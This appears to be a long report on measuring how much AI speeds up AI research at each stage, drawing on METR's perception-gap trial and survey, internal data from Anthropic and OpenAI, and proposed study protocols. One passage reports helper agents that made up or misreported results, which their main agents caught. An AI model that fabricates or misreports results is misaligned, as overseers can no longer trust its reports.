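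The judging was also uneven, because the judge had evidence that the researcher's step had led nowhere, but nobody carried out the model's step to reveal any problems with it. A Claude judge may also be biased towards the kind of suggestion that another Claude makes. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both were measured on the same moments, though some of the rise could come from suggestions that were only more persuasive.

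A better version would draw moments at random from all sessions and have people judge the two steps without knowing the outcome. For a random subset of these moments, an engineer would also restart the session from that point and try both steps.

### Interpreting the results

The most detailed evidence on analysis comes from agents working almost alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for running experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they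 would conference submissions.

The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all of the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The graders also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

The agent's problems began when results came in. On the second question, it tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on data with artificial changes. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal, although it had 110 hours left to look for a stronger test. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. Separate AI reviewers repeatedly turned down the agent's drafts, and it responded by adding caveats. The reviewers had spotted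 many of the same faults as the human graders, but they listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

The agents were much better at checking numbers. When one result briefly seemed to overturn the main finding, an agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. The main agents also caught all five cases in which their helper agents had made up or misreported results. Li's economics papers show a similar pattern. The AI papers did about as well as the human ones on robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions, but they were furthest behind at explaining why an effect occurs.

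This is thin evidence for a general weakness. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. No human team attempted the questions in six days, so there is no human baseline. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. However, the team repeated the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own software, and saw most of the same failures.

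### What AI adds to a researcher

An agent that fails when working alone may still be very useful to a researcher. If Nguyen had looked at the agent's log on the first evening, he could have told it that six failed attempts were weak evidence and that it should find some real data. The agent would have done the engineering, with five minutes of judgement from him. Conversely, a model that outperforms researchers on its own adds nothing to their work if they ignore its good suggestions.

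For ideas, a lot depends on whether the researcher can pick the good ones. Suppose her ideas and the model's have the same average quality, with the same spread around it. If she takes one from each source and always picks the better one, the expected gain is 1/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations. If she picks at random, it is zero. In between, the gain is roughly

0.56 × r

where r is the correlation between her estimate of an idea's quality and its true quality. With r = 0.3, the gain is only 0.17 standard deviations. If she were a perfect judge, even a model whose ideas were a full standard deviation worse on average would help by about 0.2, because it would sometimes get lucky.

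The 2024 comparison offers slight evidence of this. For a third group of proposals, one author picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand. Reviewers gave those ideas an overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the ideas a model had picked and 4.68 for the human ideas. Nobody reported separate results for the hand-picked ideas after execution.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied collaboration more directly. Student teams wrote 70 one-page proposals, 36 with an AI collaborator and 34 without. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality, and both groups improved their proposals when they revised them a week later. But the two groups shared only one of the 20 research questions, so easier questions in one group could have hidden a benefit or a harm from the AI.

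The study's questionnaires link 19 people to the AI condition and 31 to the human one, which suggests that the AI often replaced a second student. If so, equal quality would be a gain per person, but we still would not know whether one student with AI does better than the same student alone.

GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher marks, but the human reviewers saw essentially no advantage in them. A company that used a model to score its staff's ideas could therefore measure an uplift that human reviewers would not see.

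The Dr. Claw study, which Song and colleagues ran on their own research tool, comes closer to measuring uplift by stage. Seven AI PhD researchers used the tool, and blind raters scored their work from 1 to 5. The raters judged ideation on novelty, feasibility, coverage of the literature and clarity, and the experiment stage on the setup, the correctness of the analysis and the quality of the interpretation. Work done with Dr. Claw scored highest on average at every stage, followed by work with ordinary chatbots and then work without AI.

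Those rubrics are worth copying, but the comparison isn't, because it has problems that blind raters can't correct for. The software logged the work with Dr. Claw as it happened, while the other two conditions relied on tasks that participants could recall from the past month. They reported times in bands, one of which ran from an hour to a day. The tasks may also have differed, since a PhD student who did something without AI in 2026 probably had an unusual reason.

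Seven participants are also too few. The study used a test that ranks the participants' differences, and it corrected the p-values for three comparisons. Even if all seven had done better with Dr. Claw, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.047, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. For idea quality, the comparison with no AI gave a p-value of 0.094.

### A protocol for scoring quality

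A better study would give each researcher two assigned topics and 8 hours for each, and a coin toss would decide which proposal they write with AI. Because both conditions take equally long, any difference would show up in quality. To turn that difference into a stage speedup, the study could give some researchers 16 or 32 hours to write without AI. If proposals written in 16 hours without AI are as good as those written in 8 with it, the speedup is 2.

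Raters then score the proposals blind, after everyone has used the same template and an editor has evened out the style. If raters can still tell which proposals had AI help, their scores may reflect what they think of AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a useful check for this, in which reviewers also had to guess whether each document was an AI proposal or a recent paper. The 192 documents were split evenly between the two, so nobody could do well by always guessing the same kind. The scoring form also asks how likely the idea is to succeed, which gives the organisers a forecast to check later.

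The organisers next draw a random subset of ideas from each condition and have people carry them out. If they tested only the top-rated ideas, some scores would fall simply because luck had raised the first rating, and nobody would find out whether the raters had undervalued the rest. The people carrying them out shouldn't know which proposals had AI help, and they should record every change they make.

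Carrying out the projects is the expensive step. At the rates in the 2025 study, $20 an hour for 103 hours plus a $600 bonus, each project costs about $2,660, not counting computing and reviews. If final scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting a one-point difference takes about 23 projects per condition, or $122,000 in total. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 90 per condition, or $480,000 in total. Adjusting for early ratings doesn't lower the cost much. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the final scores, the adjustment removes only 16% of the variance.

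Agents could carry out the ideas more cheaply than people. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used an automated pipeline to turn each idea into a short research note, then compared the notes using a model that had been checked against 50 human experts. But the choice of agent can change the result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas to run on one training task, while GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. The same agent should therefore carry out every proposal, and preferably it should not be the model that helped write some of them. People should also carry out a few of the proposals as a check.

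Analysis needs a different test, because for most real results nobody knows the right answer. The organisers can create one by planting errors. Each participant gets several packages containing code, logs, results and a draft conclusion, and a coin toss decides whether they may use AI for each package. Some packages contain a single serious fault:

- duplicates across the training and test questions
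- code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, which Kong and colleagues identify as a weakness of AI-generated code
- a negative conclusion drawn from too few runs, as in the work of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested

Other packages are clean, and a few of those contain a surprising but real result. Participants name the most serious problem, if there is one, and state what the evidence supports. Asking for only one problem prevents them from submitting a long list that happens to include the right answer.

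The clean packages are essential because an assistant that objects to everything will catch every fault. Psychologists separate these abilities with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that people without AI flag 60% of the faulty packages and 10% of the clean ones, so d′ is about 1.5. With AI, they flag 80% of the faulty packages but also 35% of the clean ones, so d′ is only 1.2. They catch more faults with AI but are worse at telling good results from bad. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

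The method would also work for conceptual alignment research. The packages would contain arguments, some of which have a counterexample or a gap in a proof that the author has overlooked.

Finally, a fresh blind panel should score the executed projects again a year later, using questions the organisers fixed at the start. The panel should determine whether anyone has reproduced the main result, whether the authors have withdrawn or narrowed the claim, and how many days other people spent building on something that turned out to be false. It can also check the raters' original forecasts against what happened.

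By then the AI tools in the study will be out of date. The 2025 results already covered a model from the year before. The organisers can reuse the fault packages with each new model if they keep them off the internet, so that no model trains on the answers. The proposal test is harder to repeat, because someone has to write new proposals with the new model and then wait for the results.

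## Surveying researchers and judging how far to trust their answers

Surveys can cover every stage of research at once, and they cost far less than blind panels or randomised trials. Their main weakness is that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. METR's early-2025 trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%, but they had been 19% slower with it. The perception gap is the difference between the believed speedup and the measured slowdown, which is 39 percentage points and usually rounded to 40.

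### Why the developers didn't notice

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, but not how AI would change the time. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times for tasks with AI, and 0.59 for tasks without it. Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate. Becker and colleagues described the trial in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. On average, the economics experts predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

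Noise explains part of the gap. Each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and never did the same task both ways. Even after allowing for the forecasts, completion times varied so much that a comparison of one developer's tasks would have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.8 in either direction. So even a developer with perfect records couldn't have reliably told a 19% slowdown from a 20% time saving.

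But noise alone would have made some developers too optimistic and others too pessimistic, with little effect on the average. Something must also have pushed their beliefs upwards, though the evidence about the cause is only suggestive. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. Developers also spent more time idle when they could use AI, and they may not have remembered that time as part of the task. They were also optimistic from the start, and Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown itself, presumably because people who expect a tool to help will also use it where it doesn't.

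A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests another cause. In the reader's experience, people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their day and now go quickly, and not yet of the slower tasks that have replaced them.

### Why nobody should subtract 40 points

It is unclear how to correct other surveys by METR's gap, because at least three ways seem reasonable. The table applies each of them to two surveys from 2026, which gave medians of 3x and 4x.

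| Correction | 3x becomes | 4x becomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subtract 39 points from the percentage of time saved | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| Multiply the time taken with AI by 1.19/0.80 | 2.0x | 2.7x |
| Subtract the gap between the speedups (1.25 − 0.84) | 2.6x | 3.6x |

All three methods reproduce METR's result exactly, but they give different results for everything else. The first also has absurd consequences. It would rate even people whose work took no time as only 2.6 times faster, and people who correctly reported no effect as 39% slower. One reader of Redwood's response proposed adjusting Anthropic's 4x by METR's discrepancy and got perhaps 1.5x, which is close to what the first method gives.

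The gap is also imprecise and comes from an unusual group. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 59 points. The 16 participants used early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. Anthropic points out that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large codebases and unwritten knowledge, closely match the work its own staff choose not to give to AI. If its staff are that selective, they may overestimate their speedup by less than METR's participants did. But people who run several agents at once have much less idea how long anything took, so the error could have grown.

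### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

The most careful public survey is the one METR ran between February and April 2026. One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer the respondent's tasks would have taken without AI. Three others asked about value:

- how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement
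- what fraction of the value would remain without AI

The median speed answer was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers, because they include quick tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. It was surprised that the answers to two of the value questions didn't match, since someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months should also say that about half the value would remain. METR had also expected higher numbers from the question about copies, because two people rarely get twice as much done as one, but it saw no clear sign of this.

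METR asked respondents for one of the value estimates for three dates. The median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the period of the developer trial, which measured a speedup of 0.84x, meaning a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey respondents were mostly different people doing much more varied work, but the survey does show that people still believe there was a gain at that time.

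METR also checked each respondent's answers for consistency, giving penalty points when they conflicted, for instance if the months and copies questions differed by a factor of 3, or if one measure showed a gain and another a loss. METR removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many points, though about two-thirds had at least one flag. These checks can catch careless answers but not mistakes that respondents share. The trial's developers would have passed easily, since they gave nearly the same wrong answer before and after the trial.

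Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. With a rate that low, the result depends heavily on who chose to reply. Suppose 60% of the people who got the email have an uplift of 1.2 and the other 40% have 2.5. If the second group is three times as likely to answer, it will supply two-thirds of the replies, and the median will be 2.5 instead of 1.2. METR paid about 70% of the participants, which may have attracted some people with no strong views on AI.

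METR's employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They know about the perception gap, so they may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or they may have overcorrected. Their work might also offer fewer easy gains. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. A future survey could describe the 2025 result to a random half of its respondents before they answer. Comparing the two halves would show how much knowing the result changes people's answers, but not which half is more accurate.

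METR then checked the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It was suspicious of two more because their accounts didn't fit what it knew about agents. One person did seem to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought that was better described as a gain in speed or quantity. The last two had given too little detail to judge. METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims of a tenfold gain in value, but seven people are only 2% of the sample, so lowering their answers would barely change a median. METR didn't report a similar check of ordinary answers, or of people who might have claimed too little.

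Respondents also said how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median was 29%. This seems consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. The salaries were a model's estimates, some people offered more than their whole pay, and an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of a gain that goes mostly to the employer. METR suggests that a future survey should take away some respondents' access for a month, so that their answers have real consequences.

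### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. About 14% said they had more than doubled their output.

The survey is more useful for comparing tasks. For nearly every kind of task, respondents reported a small average fall in time spent and a larger rise in output. Some people saved a lot of time, while others spent much more, often cleaning up Claude's code or trying to understand it. Design and planning showed the smallest gains, and in interviews staff said they mostly kept high-level thinking and decisions that needed "taste" for themselves.

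Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is some evidence that AI helped less with ideation than with implementation in 2025, but its questionnaire wasn't built to compare research stages. It lists eleven kinds of task, most of them varieties of programming. The only item close to ideation is "high level design/planning", which could equally mean planning a piece of software. The closest to analysis is data science, with plotting code as the example. People rated only the tasks for which they already used Claude. The scale had five points, from a significant decrease to a significant increase, so the ratings can be used to rank tasks but not to calculate a speedup for any of them.

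The productivity question is also lopsided, with six bands of gain, from 0–20% to over 100%, but only one option for any loss. A developer who was 16% less productive and one who was 60% less productive would tick the same box, so anyone calculating an average has to guess the size of the loss. Respondents also state whether their role is mainly research or engineering, so Anthropic could compare the two groups. The form has a field for the respondent's name at the top, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees who weren't anonymous may have exaggerated the benefits of the company's product, and that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Roughly half the respondents came from open posts in internal channels, and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied.

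In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question specified the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards and other extras that inflate new-task uplift. Citing METR's findings, Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact meaning of the question. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

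Redwood's response objects that nobody outside the company can tell what the 4x means. It proposes that 4x should mean Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools, or to lose them and have all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its low-confidence guesses under that definition are about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone. The gap between 1.55 and 4 may come partly from disagreement about the facts and partly from people estimating different things.

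An earlier poll shows the same confusion. According to a reader of Redwood's response, 16 people estimated their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%. He and the respondents could all be right if he meant the company's speed and they meant the speed of their own tasks.

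### Beliefs about ideation and analysis

METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure. Nearly all of the work in that trial was implementation. Until someone makes the same comparison for ideation and analysis, nobody knows whether researchers in any of these surveys overestimate or underestimate AI's help at those stages.

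Either is plausible. A chatbot that produces twenty hypotheses in a minute feels productive, even if the researcher picks a bad one and wastes a month on it. In the 2025 experiment that had experts carry out research ideas, the AI ideas lost their early lead once reviewers saw the results, though these were reviewers' judgments, not users'. AI can also help in ways its user never notices. If a chatbot's question leads our weak-supervision researcher to drop a study that would have failed, she doesn't see the month she saved, and she may even remember the objection as her own.

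In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic says that the contributions it followed up were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases of apparent discovery, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, so staff had in effect credited it with ideation when it had done implementation. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so this check could not have found contributions that people overlooked.

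Researchers' errors in estimating AI's effect could well be larger for ideation and analysis, whether they overestimate or underestimate it. METR's developers misjudged AI's effect even though a developer learns within hours that a task is finished. A researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was good, and may never learn that she accepted the wrong explanation for a result.

### What surveys can still do

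METR still sees value in surveys of AI's effects, even though it discovered the perception gap. Some people conclude that such surveys are worthless, and one reader dismissed Anthropic's poll by saying, "Surveys are unreliable." METR argues that every other source of evidence has weaknesses too. Trials are expensive and will become more so as work without AI takes relatively longer, benchmarks may cover only tasks that are easy to score, and usage data cover only the tasks people choose to give the AI. Surveys are also easy to run inside a company. Redwood's response also calls careful surveys of staff, managers and leaders one of the best available ways to assess uplift, especially from models that the public can't use.

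Surveys may also measure relative speedups more accurately than absolute ones. If a researcher reports 4x for implementation and 1.6x for analysis and inflates both by the same factor, she is still right that AI speeds up implementation 2.5 times as much as analysis. Repeated surveys of the same people, which METR would like to run, could likewise show how speedups change over time. But these comparisons are accurate only if the bias stays the same, and there is no evidence yet that it does across stages.

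Chan and colleagues propose that companies regularly ask their researchers about AI use and productivity in coding and debugging, experiment design and execution, literature review, data analysis, writing, and reviewing AI output. For each category, researchers would estimate their percentage speedup, the hours they save per week, and how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Chan and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, since most companies already run staff surveys.

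Measuring each stage separately would require some changes to the categories. "Experiment design and execution" combines ideation with implementation, and no category covers choosing a problem. The percentage question is also ambiguous, because a "50% speed-up" could mean finishing in half the time (a speedup of 2) or working 1.5 times as fast. Hours saved are clearer but need a baseline. Saving 5 hours a week is a speedup of 2 if the work still takes 5 hours, but 1.25 if it still takes 20. Tracking researchers' time, which Chan and colleagues propose separately, would show how long the work still takes.

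They also warn that answers can drift over time. People may exaggerate a tool's benefits while it is new, then get used to it and expect more before they call a boost meaningful. Once AI has fully taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of that task as part of their job and stop reporting the gain. A stage of research could then appear to benefit less from AI even as AI does more of it.

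### A short questionnaire for each stage

Many of METR's participants complained of fatigue, so a survey that asks about each research stage should be short. Questions 2 to 5 repeat for each stage, and the others appear once.

| Question | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| 1. In your last five working days, how many hours did you spend choosing and designing studies, building and running them, interpreting results, and doing other work? | Gives time shares. The form rejects answers that don't add up to the hours worked. |
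| 2. What did you most recently finish in this stage? (A design someone else could carry out, a working run, or a claim you would defend.) | "Most recently" keeps people from choosing their most impressive example, and someone can check a named product. |
| 3. How many hours of your own attention did it take, including checking and correcting AI output? | Includes review, and excludes time when an agent worked alone. |
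| 4. How many hours would it have taken you, to the same standard, without any AI? | Avoids ambiguous percentages and allows a loss as easily as a gain. |
| 5. Without AI, would you have done it anyway, done a smaller version, or not done it? | Separates old tasks from those people do only because AI is available. |
| 6. Did AI change which idea you chose or what you concluded? If so, how likely is it that the change was for the better? | Covers quality, which the hours miss, and gives a probability to check later. |
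| 7. If you had lost AI access a month ago, what fraction of the value of your work would remain? | Covers the whole job. A random half of respondents get the version in months, to show how much the wording matters. |
| 8. In the past month, how many hours did other people spend fixing work you had done with AI? | Counts costs that fall on colleagues. "I don't know" is an allowed answer. |

Respondents will often not know the answer to the last question. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a panel of 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. A developer could honestly report a gain without ever seeing the extra review time or bugs. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work. They may be better able to answer questions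 7 and 8, but are probably less able to answer question 6, since they see the study a researcher proposed but not the ones she rejected.

The organisers should calculate a stage's speedup by dividing the total of the answers to question 4 by the total of the answers to question 3, using only products that people would have made anyway. Suppose three people report that a task took 2, 6 and 8 hours with AI and would have taken 10, 6 and 4 without it. The speedup is 20/16 = 1.25. Averaging the three individual speedups would give 2.2, because one large gain on a short task dominates the average. Conceptual researchers, who can't separate the stages, can answer questions 2 to 5 once for their interleaved work.

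Asking for hours removes an ambiguity, but it doesn't remove respondents' optimism. METR's developers also estimated their times with and without AI separately, and the 24% figure came from those forecasts. An independent party should hold the list that links names to answers, so that staff can be frank about their employer's product.

### Calibrating the answers with a trial

Suppose 300 people at a company complete the survey. The organisers choose 40 of them at random and ask each to list their next six implementation tasks. A coin toss then decides whether they may use AI for each task. After every task with AI, they answer questions 3 and 4 about it. This gives two speedups for the same people and the same kind of work, one believed and one measured, and the correction is

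correction factor = measured speedup / believed speedup

For METR's 2025 developers, the correction factor would have been 0.84/1.25, or about 0.67. If the new trial gave the same factor and the full survey gave an implementation speedup of 3, the corrected speedup would be 2. With 120 tasks in each arm, and task times as variable as in METR's trial, the margin of error from the trial alone is about 16%, so the corrected speedup could be between 1.7 and 2.3.

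A single correction factor is accurate only if everyone exaggerates by the same proportion. METR's review of the most extreme claims suggests that the largest answers may be the most inflated, so the organisers should calculate separate factors for people who claimed large gains and people who claimed small ones. Each factor would have a margin of error of about 24%, so only a big difference between them would be detectable.

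For ideation, the organisers can use the blind comparison of proposals written with and without AI, and ask the people who had AI how long an equally good proposal would have taken them without it. For analysis, people who take the planted-fault test can guess afterwards how many faults they caught and how many sound results they wrongly flagged. There is a perception gap in analysis if they think AI made them better at telling good results from bad but they scored worse with it.

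Some of the 40 will refuse to work without AI, and they are probably among the people it helps most. The organisers can still compare their survey answers with those of the people who agreed. If the refusers claim 5x and the others claim 2x, the organisers shouldn't apply a correction factor from the second group to the first.

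## Reading usage logs and output counts from AI companies

Usage logs cover heavy AI users, whom trials tend to lose because some refuse to give up AI. The logs record what the software did but don't measure how much the researcher gained from it. Outsiders also depend almost entirely on data the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as "patchy, voluntary releases".

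### Agent output by research phase

OpenAI comes closest to publishing usage by stage. It sorted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that its researchers' coding agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories. Output grew in all six between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Research and infrastructure code was already the largest category in January. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

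Planning takes so few words that its share of an agent's output would be small even if agents were excellent at it. Suppose our researcher asks an agent which of three hypotheses to test, and the answer takes 1,000 tokens. The agent then produces 400,000 tokens while writing and running the code, so planning is about 0.25% of the output. If she spent 2 hours arguing with the agent about its answer and 8 hours directing and reviewing the coding, planning took up 20% of her time with the agent. Even if she asked ten times as many planning questions, the answers would account for less than 2.5% of the tokens. The small share could still mean that agents do little for ideation, which would fit OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities.

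Trends in the shares can mislead in the same way. Planning's share can fall even if planning triples, because coding may have quadrupled. The data also cover only coding agents, so they leave out a hypothesis that a researcher talks through with an ordinary chatbot.

Counting sessions instead of tokens would give short planning conversations more weight, but it wouldn't show how useful they were. A company could randomly select 200 sessions and ask the people who ran them what each was for and whether it changed what they did next.

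OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on counting agent output. Researchers now post less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting have seen attendance fall, and one team has stopped holding them. This is better evidence of a gain in implementation than a token count, because an agent can't reduce support requests just by writing more. However, requests would also fall if infrastructure improved or if agents gave wrong but convincing answers.

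### Agent-workdays and experiments

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total runtime had been lower than total human working time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for every human day, but the figure measures only how long the agents ran.

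This calculation counts 8 hours as a workday, so 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of runtime. One agent per researcher, running day and night, would account for 24 of those hours. If OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to 1.55 agent-workdays with no loss of output.

Usage also varied widely between people, which the total does not show. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

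Anthropic's weak-supervision project gives some idea of what agents can achieve with a given runtime. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, and their computing cost about $18,000. In OpenAI's units, the agents used 100 agent-workdays and the humans perhaps 10 human workdays. Nobody knows how much of the gap the humans would have recovered in 100 days, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Dividing one runtime by the other wouldn't give a meaningful speedup, because the two groups reached different results.

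OpenAI also counts experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026 in data going back to January 2025. This number rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's available computing power had also grown significantly.

The number of experiments doesn't reflect their size. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. If researchers responded by running more but smaller experiments, the safety restriction would have raised the count. Publishing the computing power used per experiment would help test this possibility.

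Averaging only over people who run experiments can also hide a gain. If ten people run 10 experiments each, the average is 10. Suppose AI then lets five of their managers run 2 experiments each. The total rises from 100 to 110, but the average falls to 7.3.

### What counts as a successful task

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents succeed more often than they used to, but they define success differently. OpenAI uses an AI classifier on tasks for which it can find a definite outcome, and groups them by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

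Anthropic uses a Claude model to grade each session, which counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

If an agent completed 40 of 100 tasks alone, completed 45 after a correction and failed 15, its success rate would be 85% by OpenAI's definition and 40% by Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's definition, 53% of the successes would have involved an intervention. The two companies' rates are comparable only after they are converted to the same definition.

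Neither rate measures how much time people saved. Suppose a 6-hour task needs half an hour of instructions and review. If the researcher also spends 10 minutes on one correction, the task takes 40 minutes of her attention, a ninefold speedup. If corrections take two and a half hours, the task takes 3 hours of her attention, a twofold speedup. Both cases count as a success with at least one intervention.

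The success rates mostly measure implementation, where an agent's work often passes or fails by the end of a session. Even the open-ended tasks aren't necessarily ideation. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two or three days. The task involved a lot of diagnosis, but the goal was a working run.

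The content of people's interventions could be more informative than their frequency. For example, correcting an agent's file path is help with implementation, while telling it that a result is too good to be true is help with analysis. A company that labelled a few hundred interventions by stage and length would learn a lot about where its agents still need people.

### Claude's share of the code

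By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The 80% is a conservative count of merged lines, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The wider definition is probably more relevant for measuring research, since our researcher may throw away most of her training code once she has the result.

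The share of code written by AI does not translate directly into a speedup. Concluding that people who write only a fifth of the code are five times as fast assumes that they would have written all the same code without AI. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

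Another problem is that much of the code outside the 80% credited to Claude is probably not handwritten. If the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, and up to 20% of it doesn't come from Claude, that 20% could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than before. The calculation is rough because it mixes a company-wide share with a figure for the typical engineer.

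The baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic gives the eightfold figure relative to 2024 in one place and to 2021–2025 in another. Code per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two baselines differ. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, for example, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level. An eightfold rise over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold rise over the 2021–2025 average.

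Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the four years count as new-task uplift. The drop in errors shows the value of the work much better than the number of fixes does.

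Chen and Stratton compared firms and found that more code doesn't reliably lead to more finished software. Anthropic, which has its own review bottleneck, now has Claude check every proposed change before it can merge. The company found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. This figure comes without a false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how much time engineers spend on mistaken objections.

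A similar backlog may be forming in ideation. Anthropic describes a rapid increase in new ideas, initiatives and tools, far more than it can pursue. A company that counted proposals would see a large gain in ideation, even if its staff were no better at choosing among them.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype meant to cover research as well as coding. According to Mint, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and rated the work on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5.

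At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", needing only a high-level prompt and supervision. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic did not find Claude working at AL5 in any area of its research and development that it measured.

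The headline figure combines work from different stages. If implementation makes up half of the work, a total of 26% could mean that Claude leads 52% of implementation and none of the rest, or that it leads 26% of every stage. Like other logs, written records may also miss some of the ideation that people do alone.

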